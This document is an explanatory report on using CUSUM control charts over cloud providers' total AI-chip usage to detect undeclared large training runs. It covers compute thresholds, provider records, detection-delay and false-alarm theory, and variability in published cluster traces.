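# Detecting undeclared AI training runs from total cloud compute use: CUSUM charts, detection delay and the cost of false alarms

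## Undeclared training runs and what a cloud provider can see

A training run is the process by which an AI model learns from data. Thousands of specialised chips process text, images or other material for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Some governments require developers to report the largest runs, and several proposed international agreements would restrict or forbid them. These rules depend heavily on what developers choose to report, so regulators have an interest in detecting unreported runs.

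A cloud company that rents out AI chips knows how much work its chips do in total, and a very large training run ought to push that total up. One possible way to detect an undeclared run is to monitor the total with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a standard statistical tool for spotting a small, lasting rise. The chart adds up departures from the normal level, resets to zero whenever the sum would turn negative, and raises an alarm once the sum passes a set threshold. It is an open question whether such a chart could expose an undeclared run, how long that would take, and how many false alarms it would raise.

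### Why regulators count in FLOP

Each step of training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to change the model's parameters. Rahman and Tajdari note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that the backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires only forward passes.

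Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A run's total FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the chips actually reach (their utilisation), and the length of the run. Developers can also estimate the total from the sizes of the model and its dataset. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

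The same study explains why lawmakers chose this number. Models trained with more compute (computing power) have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without reading anyone's code. Compute also tracks cost, so the burden falls on the richest companies.

The exact thresholds have a weaker basis. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably chose this threshold to match the most advanced models of the time. They recommend raising it to 10^26, because compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024 and the lower threshold now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, in force from October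 2023 to January 2025, used 10^26. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that this threshold excluded the systems that existed then but covered the next generation. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26. The researcher Sara Hooker has objected that neither number has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues largely accept this, and defend the threshold as a way to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, without claiming that danger begins at a particular amount of compute.

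The threshold determines how large a run a detector must find. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That looks high, because at the H100's usual rating of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips. These two figures put the run at roughly 80 to 130 million chip-hours, and a run at the EU's threshold would use a tenth of that.

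### What "undeclared" means

Under a domestic reporting duty, a large run is usually lawful, and the offence is failing to report it. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. Erben and colleagues distinguish between reporting a run but understating its size and not reporting it at all. Only the second makes a run undeclared in the sense used here. They also think that shortly before the main training begins, when developers commit the chips, they can be fairly sure that the model will meet the threshold. A notification that arrives on time might therefore come before any rise in compute use.

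An international agreement could go much further and forbid the run itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 H100 chips), with a parallel limit on memory. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) borrows two terms from arms control for what inspectors would then have to check. They are completeness, which means that inspectors have accounted for every chip that could train a model, and correctness, which means that the chips they know about are doing what their owners declared.

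A cloud provider's total can only help verify correctness, because it doesn't include chips in a hidden warehouse. The number of chips left out could be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a perfect chart at every large provider would not detect a training run on those chips.

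### How developers get chips, and what providers record

A developer can rent chips on demand and pay by the second or the hour, reserve a cluster for days or months, or use data centres that it or a close partner owns. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with a handful of companies that run the largest data centres. They count a company's internal computing as cloud provision so that no company can escape a rule by renting from itself. A run that needs tens of thousands of linked chips for three months will almost certainly use a reserved cluster or an owned one.

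A customer pays for a reserved cluster whether or not its chips are busy. If the provider adds up the hours billed, the total jumps on the day the reservation starts and then stays flat, whatever the customer does next. To see a training run start on idle chips, the provider has to add up the hours the chips worked. Heim and colleagues make a similar distinction between a customer's theoretical compute budget, which follows from the hardware it has rented, and an empirical one, which requires measurements from the machines.

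Cloud providers already have most of the data needed to detect undeclared training runs. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the public privacy policies of several more. The table below summarizes their findings.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers hold it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, billing addresses, card details | Yes | Much of it |
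| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring from such records as deployable today, but notes that each company's records cover only its own machines. Nobody adds up the records across providers, and they leave out computers that other companies run on their own premises.

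The row on machines is a problem for a chart that tracks the hours machines spend working. Billing data are the hardest to falsify, but they record what customers rented, which may differ from what they used. Readings of how busy each chip is are closer to actual use, but not every provider keeps them.

### One workload, one customer, the whole fleet

A provider can look at these records at three levels of detail. The finest is the single workload, meaning one job on one set of chips, where the aim is to tell what kind of job it is. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine routine chip readings, including power, temperature and memory use. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without access to code or data, but mistook about 3% of the other work for training. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences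 of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

At the customer level, the provider adds up all the compute a single customer uses, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The total is an upper limit on the largest run the customer could have carried out, but it does not show how the customer used the chips, because one large run, twenty small ones and a popular chatbot can all use the same number of chip-hours. Few customers at any provider rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so the list of candidates is short. The obvious way to evade this accounting is to divide the run among accounts or companies, but Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, believe providers could usually detect this.

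At the coarsest level, the fleet, a provider reports one figure per period for the total use of all its AI chips, or all those in one region. The figure shows only how total use changes. This helps protect customers' privacy, because the provider hands over no names, no code and no account of what any customer is doing. Heim and colleagues already favour giving governments aggregated, anonymised usage statistics, though to follow trends in AI development and access to compute rather than to detect undeclared training runs. But where one AI company rents most of a region's chips, the region's total is very nearly that company's own record. Providers may also regard even the overall figure as a trade secret.

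The provider gives up sensitivity in exchange for this privacy. The FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Detection at Multi-Million Dollar Cloud Spend Scale* describes a pharmaceutical company whose engineers started three very large rented machines in Sydney for a test. The machines cost about $98,000 a month, less than 3% of a monthly cloud bill of more than $3.5 million. Parshall's figures for the electricity grid show how quickly a load becomes hard to see as the total grows. A group of 16 H100 chips draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling. This is half or more of the capacity of a transformer that serves a few homes, between 1% and 5% of one phase of a typical neighbourhood feeder line, and about 0.01% of the load at a transmission substation. A run of 10^26 FLOP is thousands of times bigger than this group of chips, but a large provider's fleet is also thousands of times bigger.

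A second problem is that total chip-hours stay the same when a customer switches busy chips from inference to training, so a more sensitive chart would not help. The total rises only if the run brings idle chips into use or the customer adds new chips.

Total electricity use is, on its own, a poor substitute for a provider's count of chip-hours, though a regulator who distrusts that count might prefer it because a meter outside the building is harder to tamper with. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation a trusted power meter can rule out, assuming that the declared work really ran and that the operator was trying to cheat. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's clock speed and voltage. The operator controls all of these, and can therefore run the declared work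 with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the paper calculates that in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do, in the declared format, over the entire period. That figure is a deliberately cautious upper bound, but one schedule tested in the paper hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. With further powers for the inspector, such as re-running the declared work, the bound fell as low as 0.059.

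### The proposal

In the simplest form of the proposal, a provider adds up the hours its AI chips spent working each day, separately for each region. It subtracts the hours used by declared training runs and compares the remainder with a baseline, which is the level and pattern of use it would expect if there were no undeclared run. It then enters the difference in a CUSUM chart. Billing systems would also allow hourly totals, but daily totals are frequent enough. Erben and colleagues estimate that a full run usually lasts two to six months, so the chart would have about 60 to 180 daily figures during a run.

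Who keeps the chart and who receives the alarm depends on who might be hiding a training run. Under a domestic duty, that is a customer, so the provider's compliance staff could run the chart and respond to an alarm by checking customer-level records. They would go to the regulator only if some customer's use remained unexplained. Under an international agreement, or where a laboratory trains in its own data centres, the provider may be hiding the run itself. An outside inspectorate would then have to compute the chart from figures it could check independently. Ansari found no means of doing so in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom, all of which rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

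In the domestic version, a provider that already holds a record for each customer has little reason to consult a total that omits most of that information. The fleet total is most useful when the observer is an outsider who isn't allowed to see customer records, or when a developer has spread a run over so many accounts that none stands out. In both situations, an alarm could justify examining more detailed records, but it could not identify the customer or establish that the extra work was training.

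No publication up to early December 2026 describes using a CUSUM chart on a cloud provider's total compute use to find undeclared training runs, and no provider or government has announced that it operates one, though a company could do so privately. Erben and colleagues devote a section to verifying that no runs are undeclared, and discuss identity checks on large customers and maps of large clusters, but not this method. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Five of the proposals include reports of compute use, but the measures listed do not include change detection on totals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a different approach, in which data centre operators would show that a large enough share of their chip-hours did not go into a big training run.

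The components exist separately. *Event-based Detection of Changes in IaaS Performance Signatures* (2020) uses a CUSUM chart to detect shifts in the performance of rented cloud machines. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM chart as a "governance trigger" for changes in a model's behaviour. Parshall looks for undeclared computing in grid data by comparing the average load and steadiness of individual sites. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of training in a facility's power draw and do not use the overall level.

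The closest match in method comes from grid engineering. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, applied a CUSUM chart to an index of how closely power use at several substations moves together, so that grid operators could notice when data centres sharing a training job surge at once. In a simulation with three data centres, the method caught 52% of the time windows in which the loads were synchronised and raised false alarms in 20.8% of the normal ones. Those rates are weak evidence of how well a chart would work on a fleet's total compute use. The surges lasted between 1 and 38 seconds, and the method mostly missed the brief, weak ones because they ended before the sum could build up, whereas a training run that lasts for months would give a chart far more time.

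## Statistical theory: how a CUSUM chart works and what it guarantees

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, introduced the CUSUM chart in 1954 for inspecting factory output. After measuring each item, an inspector has to decide whether to stop the line. Stopping too readily wastes good production, and waiting too long produces scrap. Anyone monitoring a fleet's total daily compute use would face the same choice about when to investigate. Statisticians can now calculate both risks in advance if the data meet strict conditions.

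### The running sum by hand

The chart needs a baseline mean and a standard deviation, which measures how far ordinary days stray from that mean. Each day's total becomes a score, z, the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds the mean. The running sum S then follows one rule:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

The chart raises an alarm on the first day that S_t exceeds the threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps the sum near zero on ordinary days. The reset at zero prevents a long period without a training run from building up a deficit that would mask the start of a later one.

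Suppose that a fleet normally works 1,000 units of chip time a day with a standard deviation of 20, and that an undeclared run starts on day 5 and adds 20 units a day. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, eleven invented days might look like this:

| Day | Total use | z | z − k | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,006 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 990 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 984 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
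| 5 (run starts) | 1,028 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1,012 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1,042 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1,006 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1,036 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,030 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 11 | 1,022 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the seventh day of the run. Even the highest daily total, on day 7, is only 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a value that high occurs by chance about one day in 56. The alarm is earlier than is typical because the seven days of the run happen to average 1.26 standard deviations above the baseline, although the run itself added only 1.

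This chart detects only rises, which is all a search for hidden runs requires. Adding a second sum to detect falls would roughly double the number of false alarms.

### Why the allowance is half the shift

The rule was to some extent improvised. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) notes that Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and performed well, and that the proofs of its quality came later. But the rule also follows from a standard way of weighing evidence, the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable a reading is if the change has happened than if it has not. The value is positive when the reading favours a change and negative when it counts against one.

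Let the daily scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 before the run and mean δ during it. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading z is then

log [f1(z) / f0(z)] = δz − δ²/2 = δ (z − δ/2)

where f0 and f1 are the probability densities before and after the change. Dividing by δ leaves z − δ/2, which is the daily step of the chart when k = δ/2. A chart with that allowance therefore adds up the evidence for a shift of size δ, in different units. A threshold of h on the chart equals δh on the log-likelihood scale. The average step is −δ/2 before the run and +δ/2 during it, so the same sum that drifts down on ordinary days climbs once the run begins.

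Nobody knows when a run will start, so Veeravalli and Banerjee derive the chart by calculating the total evidence for every possible starting day and keeping the largest. The running sum equals this maximum because it resets at zero. The most likely starting day is the one after the sum was last at zero. In the example, the sum was last at zero on day 4, which correctly puts the start of the run on day 5. An investigator could compare this rough date with customers' reservations.

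### How often, and how late

Two averages describe a chart's performance. The average time between false alarms, or ARL0 (for "average run length"), is the expected number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from the start of a training run to the alarm. Unless stated otherwise, the delays below are averages for a training run that starts when the sum is at zero, which gives the longest average delay.

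The statistician David Siegmund found a formula that approximates both:

average time to alarm ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

Here Δ is the average daily step, which is the true shift minus k. If Δ is zero, the answer is b². The formula treats the running sum as a continuous random motion, and the added 1.166 corrects for the real sum moving in daily jumps and overshooting its boundaries.

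For k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. With no training run, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 938 readings, or one false alarm in about 2.6 years of daily data. With a run that adds one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5 and the formula gives a detection delay of 10.3 days. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) solves the underlying equations numerically and checks the results by simulation. At a threshold of 5.07, it reports an ARL0 of 999 and a delay of 10.25, compared with 1,008 and 10.5 from Siegmund's formula.

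Their tables also show how the delay depends on the size of the shift. Each chart below has an allowance of half the shift it is meant to detect, and the entries give the delay as a number of readings.

| Shift size (δ) | ARL0 = 100 | ARL0 = 1,000 | ARL0 = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 30.6 | 48.6 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 243 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 819 | 5,637 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds between four and five days to the detection delay, whether ARL0 starts at 100 or 1,000 days. The delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0, and for a very large ARL0 it approaches 2 ln(ARL0)/δ². Raising the threshold h from 5 to about 9.3 makes false alarms about 78 times rarer, going from one every 2.6 years of daily data to one every 200 years, and lengthens the delay from about 10 days to 19. The nine extra days are short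 compared with a training run that lasts two to six months.

The simple formula overstates the delay by about 3.6 days at δ = 1, whether the ARL0 is 1,000 or 10,000. At δ = 0.1 and an ARL0 of 1,000, it gives 1,382 days when the true delay is 243. Siegmund's formula is accurate in both cases and is better for planning.

Small shifts are the main difficulty because the detection delay depends on the square of δ. A run that raises total use by a tenth of a standard deviation would take 243 days to detect at an ARL0 of 1,000, by which time most training runs would be over. At a hundredth of a standard deviation, the true alarm would come barely sooner than a false one. Halving the ordinary variation in the baseline doubles δ. At an ARL0 of 1,000, doubling δ from 0.5 to 1.0 cuts the delay from 30.6 days to 10.3, while keeping δ at 0.5 and accepting ten times as many false alarms would cut it only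 to 14.4. A better forecast of normal use can therefore shorten the delay more than a large cut in the threshold.

Individual delays also vary widely around these averages. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, plot one simulated series in which the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations at reading 500, too small a change to see by eye. With a threshold of 2 on the log-likelihood scale, the chart raised an alarm 60 readings later, while a threshold of 1 produced a false alarm at reading 112. The delay of 60 readings was well below the average of 243 that Moustakides and colleagues calculated for almost the same threshold.

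A designer also has to guess δ to set k. By Siegmund's formula, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 38 days to detect a shift of 0.5, compared with about 30 days for a chart designed for that shift with the same ARL0. For a shift of 0.25, the figures are 142 and 82 days. The first chart still detects larger shifts than expected quickly, taking about four days for a shift of 2. Choosing k for the smallest run that matters is therefore safer.

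A legal threshold in FLOP fixes the total size of a run, but the developer can still choose how long the run lasts, so the threshold does not determine that smallest shift. Spreading the same computation over twice as many days halves δ and, by the simple formula, quadruples the delay.

### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

Page proposed the chart and the two averages for judging it, but did not show that it was the best possible. His measure of delay assumed that the change was present from the first reading. In *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the Caltech mathematician Gary Lorden's work, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain that this is too narrow because a good procedure should be fast whenever the change occurs. However, no procedure with a given ARL0 is the fastest for every possible starting date.

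In 1971, Lorden proposed judging each procedure by its worst case, meaning the average delay for the least favourable starting date and the least favourable run of readings before that date. He proved that, as ARL0 grows without limit, the percentage by which any other procedure with the same ARL0 could shorten this delay relative to the CUSUM chart shrinks to zero.

His proof starts from a simpler kind of test. A new test begins every day, looks for a rise that started on that day, and has at most a probability α of ever giving a false alarm. Lorden showed that if nothing changes, the first alarm from any of these tests takes at least 1/α days on average. If the rise is there from the first day, the tests together raise an alarm at least as early, on average, as the first test would alone. A CUSUM chart is equivalent to running all these tests, so setting its threshold to ln(ARL0) on the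 log-likelihood scale guarantees at least the desired ARL0. The delay is then roughly ln(ARL0)/I, where I is the average evidence per reading after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a normal shift I is δ²/2, which is where 2 ln(ARL0)/δ² comes from.

The guarantee is conservative. At δ = 1 and h = 5, it ensures an ARL0 of at least 148, but the actual value is about 940. A designer who used the guarantee to choose h for an ARL0 of 940 would set h at 6.8 and have a detection delay of 14 days, although h = 5 gives about the same ARL0 with a delay of 10 days.

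In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM chart is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at every ARL0 above 1, not only at very large ones, as long as the threshold produces that ARL0 exactly. If the theorem's conditions hold, no other chart with the same ARL0 can detect undeclared runs from the same totals with a shorter worst-case delay, so any large gain has to come from better data or a steadier baseline.

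Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, argue that Lorden's worst case is too pessimistic. They prefer Moshe Pollak's criterion, which keeps the worst starting date but averages over the earlier readings. Lorden's criterion has a useful interpretation for surveillance, however. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a result by Moustakides in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. The expected delay matches Lorden's criterion if the adversary can see the data, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how the test performs.

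For a CUSUM chart the two delays are equal, because the worst moment is any day when the sum is at zero. At δ = 1 and an ARL0 of 1,000, Moustakides and colleagues calculated a delay of 9.79 readings for a change that comes long after monitoring began, and 10.25 for one at the worst moment. A developer who could watch the provider's chart and pick the ideal starting day would therefore delay detection by only about half a day. The theorem assumes that the adversary controls only the date, so it gives no guarantee against a developer who also controls the size and shape of the rise, for instance by adding chips slowly.

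The conditions are that every reading is independent of the others, that all readings before the change follow one distribution and all readings after it follow another, and that the designer knows both distributions. Readings of total compute use are unlikely to be independent, since busy days tend to follow busy days.

Part of the theory still holds when the readings are not independent. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that a generalised CUSUM chart is still close to optimal for a very large ARL0 if each step uses the probability of the new reading given all the earlier ones. The designer then needs an accurate model of how each day's reading depends on the earlier ones, which is harder to obtain than a mean and a standard deviation.

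### Rival charts

The oldest alternative is the Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s and 1930s. It raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. With the usual limits of three standard deviations on either side, an ordinary reading has a 0.27% chance of causing a false alarm, so ARL0 is about 370 readings. At 30 readings an hour, as in the factory that *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes, that is 12.3 hours of production. With daily totals, it is just over a year.

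A Shewhart chart uses only the latest reading, so it is slow to detect small, lasting shifts. A one-sided Shewhart chart with the same ARL0 as the CUSUM chart in the example would need a limit of 3.07 standard deviations. It would take about 52 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 10 for the CUSUM chart. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart would be slightly faster, taking just over two days compared with about two and a half. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. A provider could run both charts and accept some extra false alarms, but a training run large enough to stand out on its first day would be easy to notice without a chart.

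The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is a much closer competitor to the CUSUM chart. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days, whereas the CUSUM chart keeps only the evidence for the most likely one. Its update is R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × Λ_t, where Λ_t is the likelihood ratio of the new reading. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in 2009 that the procedure has the shortest average delay when the change comes long after monitoring begins and the operator restarts the procedure after each of many false alarms.

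That is a fair description of monitoring a cloud fleet for years, but the benefit is small. At δ = 1 and an ARL0 of 1,000, Moustakides and colleagues report a delay of 9.64 readings for such late changes with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, against 9.79 with CUSUM. In the worst case, Shiryaev–Roberts is slower, at 11.14 readings against 10.25. The gaps are wider at δ = 0.1, where Shiryaev–Roberts takes 194 readings against CUSUM's 206 for late changes, but 299 against 243 in the worst case. Either method would work for compute totals, and the CUSUM chart is easier to explain to a provider or a court.

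Other tests avoid guessing δ. The generalised likelihood ratio test calculates the evidence for every possible starting day and every shift size above some minimum, and uses the largest value. For a rise in a normal mean, this amounts to dividing the total excess since each possible starting day by the square root of the number of days, and raising an alarm if the largest result passes a limit. In the worked example, the seven days from day 5 to day 11 have a total excess of 8.8, which gives 8.8/√7 ≈ 3.3. Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a very large ARL0, a test of this kind is about as fast as a CUSUM chart designed for the true shift, whatever its size. A related test, which averages the evidence over a range of plausible shift sizes, has the same property.

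Neither test reduces to a simple running sum, so the operator has to keep past readings, or at least a recent window of them. Veeravalli and Banerjee treat this as a practical drawback, but it hardly matters with one reading a day. The greater drawback is that a search over many sizes is more likely to produce a high value by chance, so the threshold has to be higher for the same ARL0. That seems acceptable for undeclared runs, because their size is very uncertain.

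### What the average conceals

An ARL0 of 938 days means that the average time to a false alarm is about two and a half years. When readings are independent, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, which describes events that are equally likely on any day. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves this for charts with high thresholds. The chance of a false alarm within m days is then about 1 − exp(−m/ARL0). For an ARL0 of 938 days, this is 17% in the first 180 days and 32% in the first year.

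False alarms become more frequent when a provider keeps a separate chart for each region. Fifty independent charts, each with an ARL0 of 938 days, would together produce a false alarm every 19 days on average. With the higher threshold of 9.3, the interval would be about four years.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) compares such a calculation with data from patients recovering from heart attacks. With an ARL0 of 180 measurements, 28% of patients would be expected to have a false alarm within the first 60 measurements, but 39% of the surviving patients had an alarm in that time. With an ARL0 of about 1,203, 5% would be expected to have one and 23% did. The paper concludes that the survivors' potassium levels did change, though less than those of the patients who died. Dependence between successive measurements may also have contributed to the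 extra alarms. ARL0 describes only the alarms that chance produces in a stable process, so an operator should expect more alarms than it implies.

Polunchenko and Tartakovsky call ARL0 a "questionable" summary unless the time to a false alarm has roughly this exponential pattern. In an extreme case, a procedure that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time, and after 2,000 days otherwise, has an ARL0 of about 1,000 days despite being of little practical use. They accept ARL0 as a measure for independent readings. For dependent readings, *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) warns that even a very large ARL0 does not ensure a small chance of a false alarm in a given period.

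Both works favour limiting that chance directly. The designer chooses a window length m and requires that, in any m consecutive readings, the probability of a false alarm stays below a set level, given that none has occurred before. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) notes that, for a suitable window, this is a stricter requirement than a minimum ARL0. It is also easier for a regulator to use, because it can match a commitment such as a chance of at most 5% that an innocent provider faces an investigation in any six months. If daily totals were independent, a CUSUM chart would meet that limit with an ARL0 of about 3,500 days and would detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 13 days.

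A designer can also control false alarms without assuming independence. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) studies charts that raise an alarm whenever a reading that extreme would have a probability of at most α under normal conditions. No matter how the readings depend on one another, the chance of a false alarm within m readings is at most mα, and ARL0 is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, about half its value for independent readings. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 180 days, α would have to be about 1 in 3,600. The alarm limit would then be 3.45 standard deviations, and a shift of one standard deviation would take about 140 days to detect if the readings were independent. Anytime-valid tests, which accumulate evidence over time, are another way to control false alarms.

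The formulas also assume that the operator knows the baseline, but in practice it is estimated from past data. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) examines this problem for a different chart, which monitors variability using a weighted average that favours recent readings. The paper sets the limits so that the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 readings is 25%. ARL0 is then about 3,450 if the baseline variance is known and about 6,800 if it is estimated. The higher figure is misleading as a measure of safety, because the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 readings is still 25%, and very early false alarms become more likely as the baseline sample gets smaller.

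A CUSUM chart is similarly sensitive to an error in the baseline mean. A mean estimated from 60 independent days has a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, ordinary days look slightly too busy. By Siegmund's formula, the ARL0 of the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 then falls from 938 days to about 330. An estimate that is too high by the same amount raises ARL0 to about 2,900 days, but the chart takes longer to detect real runs.

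## Records of real clusters: how much compute use varies without any hidden run

The guarantees for a CUSUM chart assume that each day's reading is independent of the one before and that the baseline stays constant. Several companies and universities have published traces, which are logs of the jobs run on their clusters. In the most detailed traces, compute use violates both assumptions.

### The published traces

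The most useful trace covers six months on ASI, a shared Alibaba cluster of 155,410 AI chips, and is described in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The company's departments use the cluster to train models, serve them to users (online inference), run batches of work that can wait (offline inference), and write and test code. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Meiyi Li, 2026) uses the same trace to estimate the whole fleet's electricity demand hour by hour. The trace has no power readings, so the estimate is based on how many chips each job held and how busy they were. The resulting series is still the nearest public equivalent to the total that a provider would chart.

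The older traces are much smaller. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) introduced Microsoft's Philly trace in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, and it was the most popular trace for years. In *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) doubt that Philly reflects modern clusters, because jobs in their own trace, Helios, requested more than twice as many chips on average. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) published an earlier Alibaba trace, PAI. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analysed a month of Google's general computing in *Borg*. The Acme trace, from *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), covers two clusters that one organisation used to develop language models. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for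 AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used measured chip power from TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster.

| Trace | Period | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | August–December 2017 | One cluster | Training |
| Borg (Google) | May 2019 | Eight clusters | General computing |
| PAI (Alibaba) | Two months, 2020 | 6,742 GPUs | Machine-learning jobs |
| Helios | Six months, 2020 | 6,416 GPUs in four clusters | Deep-learning jobs |
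| TX-Gaia (MIT) | February–October 2021 | 448 GPUs | Research |
| Acme | Six months, 2023 | 4,704 GPUs in two clusters | Language-model development, no serving |
| ASI (Alibaba) | Six months, 2025 | 155,410 GPUs | Training, inference and development |

Neither paper on ASI reports the standard deviation of daily totals with growth and weekly cycles removed, which is the number most needed for a CUSUM chart. Anyone could calculate it from the public trace.

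### Cycles and correlated days

At Alibaba, training and online-inference jobs both request far more chips during the day than late at night, according to Li, Yang and colleagues. But Meiyi Li estimates that the fleet's total demand swings by only about 6% of its average within a typical day, partly because chips that serve models keep drawing power when few requests arrive. TX-Gaia has almost no daily cycle. When Yao and colleagues forecast its power use by repeating the value from the same time the day before, the error was 1.5 to 5 times that of their best model.

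Daily totals average out the cycle within each day, but not the weekly one. Alibaba's offline-inference jobs use their chips much less at weekends. If a chart used a single baseline for all seven days, its running sum would tend to climb from Monday to Friday even with no hidden run.

Autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, is a bigger problem. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Meiyi Li calculates 0.950 for readings 24 hours apart and 0.846 for readings a week apart. Both figures include the fleet's growth, which makes nearby readings alike, so the correlation in the ordinary ups and downs must be lower, though it is unlikely to be zero. On TX-Gaia, jobs longer than a day account for 70% of GPU-hours, and a job that runs through Monday and Tuesday raises both days' totals.

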